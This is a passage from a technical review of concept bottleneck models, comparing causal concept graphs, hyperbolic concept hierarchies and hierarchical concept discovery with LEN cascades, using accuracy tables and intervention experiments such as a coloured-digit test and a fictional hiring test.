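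The graph can come from experts or from an automatic procedure by De Felice and colleagues. In this procedure, an algorithm finds possible connections in the data, then a language model with access to background literature sets the direction of uncertain ones or removes them. On five synthetic datasets with known graphs, the number of incorrect connections ranged from 1, in a graph with 8 true connections, to 22, in a graph with 66. The automatic graphs were much closer to the true ones than an ordinary flat bottleneck, which had between 11 and 117 incorrect connections. However, there were still seven incorrect connections on one dataset with 17 true ones.

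The following table compares the accuracy of this model with that of an opaque neural network and an ordinary bottleneck with a linear classifier:

| Task | Opaque network | Flat bottleneck | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth in photographs of faces | 75.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| Survival in a modified version of CUB | 60.3% | 56.8% | 58.1% |
| Collapsed lung in X-rays | 80.0% | 76.6% | 80.5% |
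| Breathlessness in synthetic patients | 71.0% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| The same, with some concepts removed | 71.0% | 56.0% | 70.8% |

The graph lowers accuracy by about two points on the birds and by little or nothing elsewhere. In the last row, where the researchers removed concepts that the prediction needed, the flat bottleneck lost 15 points and the causal model less than one. De Felice and colleagues explain that the vectors Uᵢ carry the remaining information from the input, which makes them a side channel in Debot and Marra's terms. The small loss in accuracy is therefore only partly good news for interpretability. A strict LEN cascade would have lost accuracy here, as the flat bottleneck did, but its rules would have covered everything that influenced the result.

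### What the graph does to interventions

De Felice and colleagues tested corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true values, level by level through the graph. They report that their model improved more than the alternatives, with fewer corrections. Part of this advantage comes from their measure, which counts the accuracy of all later concepts as well as the final class. Correcting "smoker" in a graph can improve the prediction for "bronchitis", but an ordinary bottleneck has no connections between concepts that would allow this.

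In an experiment with coloured digits, all the odd digits were green in the training images, while the even ones were green in the test images. Every model learned the misleading association and did badly on the test images. When the researchers then corrected the concept for the digit itself, the causal model's accuracy on odd and even rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model, because the language model had removed the connection from colour to parity. The other models still had that connection, so the incorrect colour information still affected their answers. Leaving colour out of the inputs to the last LEN could give a LEN cascade the same protection.

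In another experiment, a fictional employer hires actors from their photographs. The concept "attractive" affects "qualified", and "qualified" and "pointy nose" together determine "should be hired". De Felice and colleagues measured how much changing "attractive" altered the hiring decision, then fixed "qualified" and measured again:

| Model | Effect before | Effect after |
|---|---|---|
| Flat bottleneck, linear | 12.3% | 21.9% |
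| Flat bottleneck, non-linear | 12.5% | 11.8% |
| Bottleneck that models correlations between concepts | 30.9% | 14.8% |
| Causal graph | – | 0.0% |

The influence is zero because of the wiring. Once "qualified" has a fixed value, "attractive" has no remaining path to the decision. In the flat bottlenecks, each concept has its own direct connection to the class. A LEN cascade would also block the influence if its last LEN received only "qualified" and "pointy nose".

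Despite this result, the actor's looks could still affect the decision through the weights θ in the equation for "should be hired", which depend on a vector computed from the photograph. The test changes the concept "attractive" but not the photograph. Comparing two photographs with the same values for "qualified" and "pointy nose" could detect this influence. In a cascade that passes on only true-or-false concepts, the last LEN would have to make the same decision for both photographs.

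Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, also connect concepts in a graph, to make the structure behind each decision visible. They report that their models generalise as well as ones whose structure is hidden. De Felice and colleagues criticise these models for capturing associations rather than real causes. A graph can accurately show which concepts a model uses to predict others even if those links are not causal in the world. Such a graph is enough for auditing a classifier, but predicting what a treatment would do requires one that captures the real causes.

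### Concepts that contain other concepts

Some hierarchies nest categories, such as dogs within animals. In an ordinary bottleneck, a person can set "animal" to 0 while "dog" remains active, which is contradictory. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses this by representing concepts as points in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits trees because the available room grows rapidly with distance from the centre. Each concept has a cone around it that contains its more specific versions. When a user switches off "animal", the model also switches off everything in its cone, including "dog".

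This propagates a correction downwards, which a LEN cascade cannot do. A single change can remove a whole branch of irrelevant concepts, so the user needs to make fewer corrections. But the cones have to be right. If the cone for "animal" included "leather", switching off "animal" in a photograph of a leather sofa would wrongly remove "leather" too. Downward propagation also makes sense only for removal, because a photograph with no animal has no dog, but one with an animal doesn't necessarily have a dog.

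For V-Dem, downward propagation would rarely have a unique answer, because the index alone doesn't determine which indicators to change. If free association is false, there might be a party ban, or the opposition might lack independence, or both.

The other obstacle for a cascade is the need for labels at every level. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) presents a method that needs labels only for the broadest concepts and discovers several levels of narrower ones. As a hypothetical example, given labels for "vegetable", it might find groups that correspond to onions and carrots. The paper reports that people can understand the discovered concepts, that the models remain accurate, and that corrections at several levels can improve the predictions.

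A person still has to name these discovered concepts, as with the patterns from a sparse autoencoder, and there is the same risk of misleading rules. The method also builds on concept embeddings, but a LEN would need a single value for each concept that it could treat as true or false. Its rules would leave out any other information in the embeddings.
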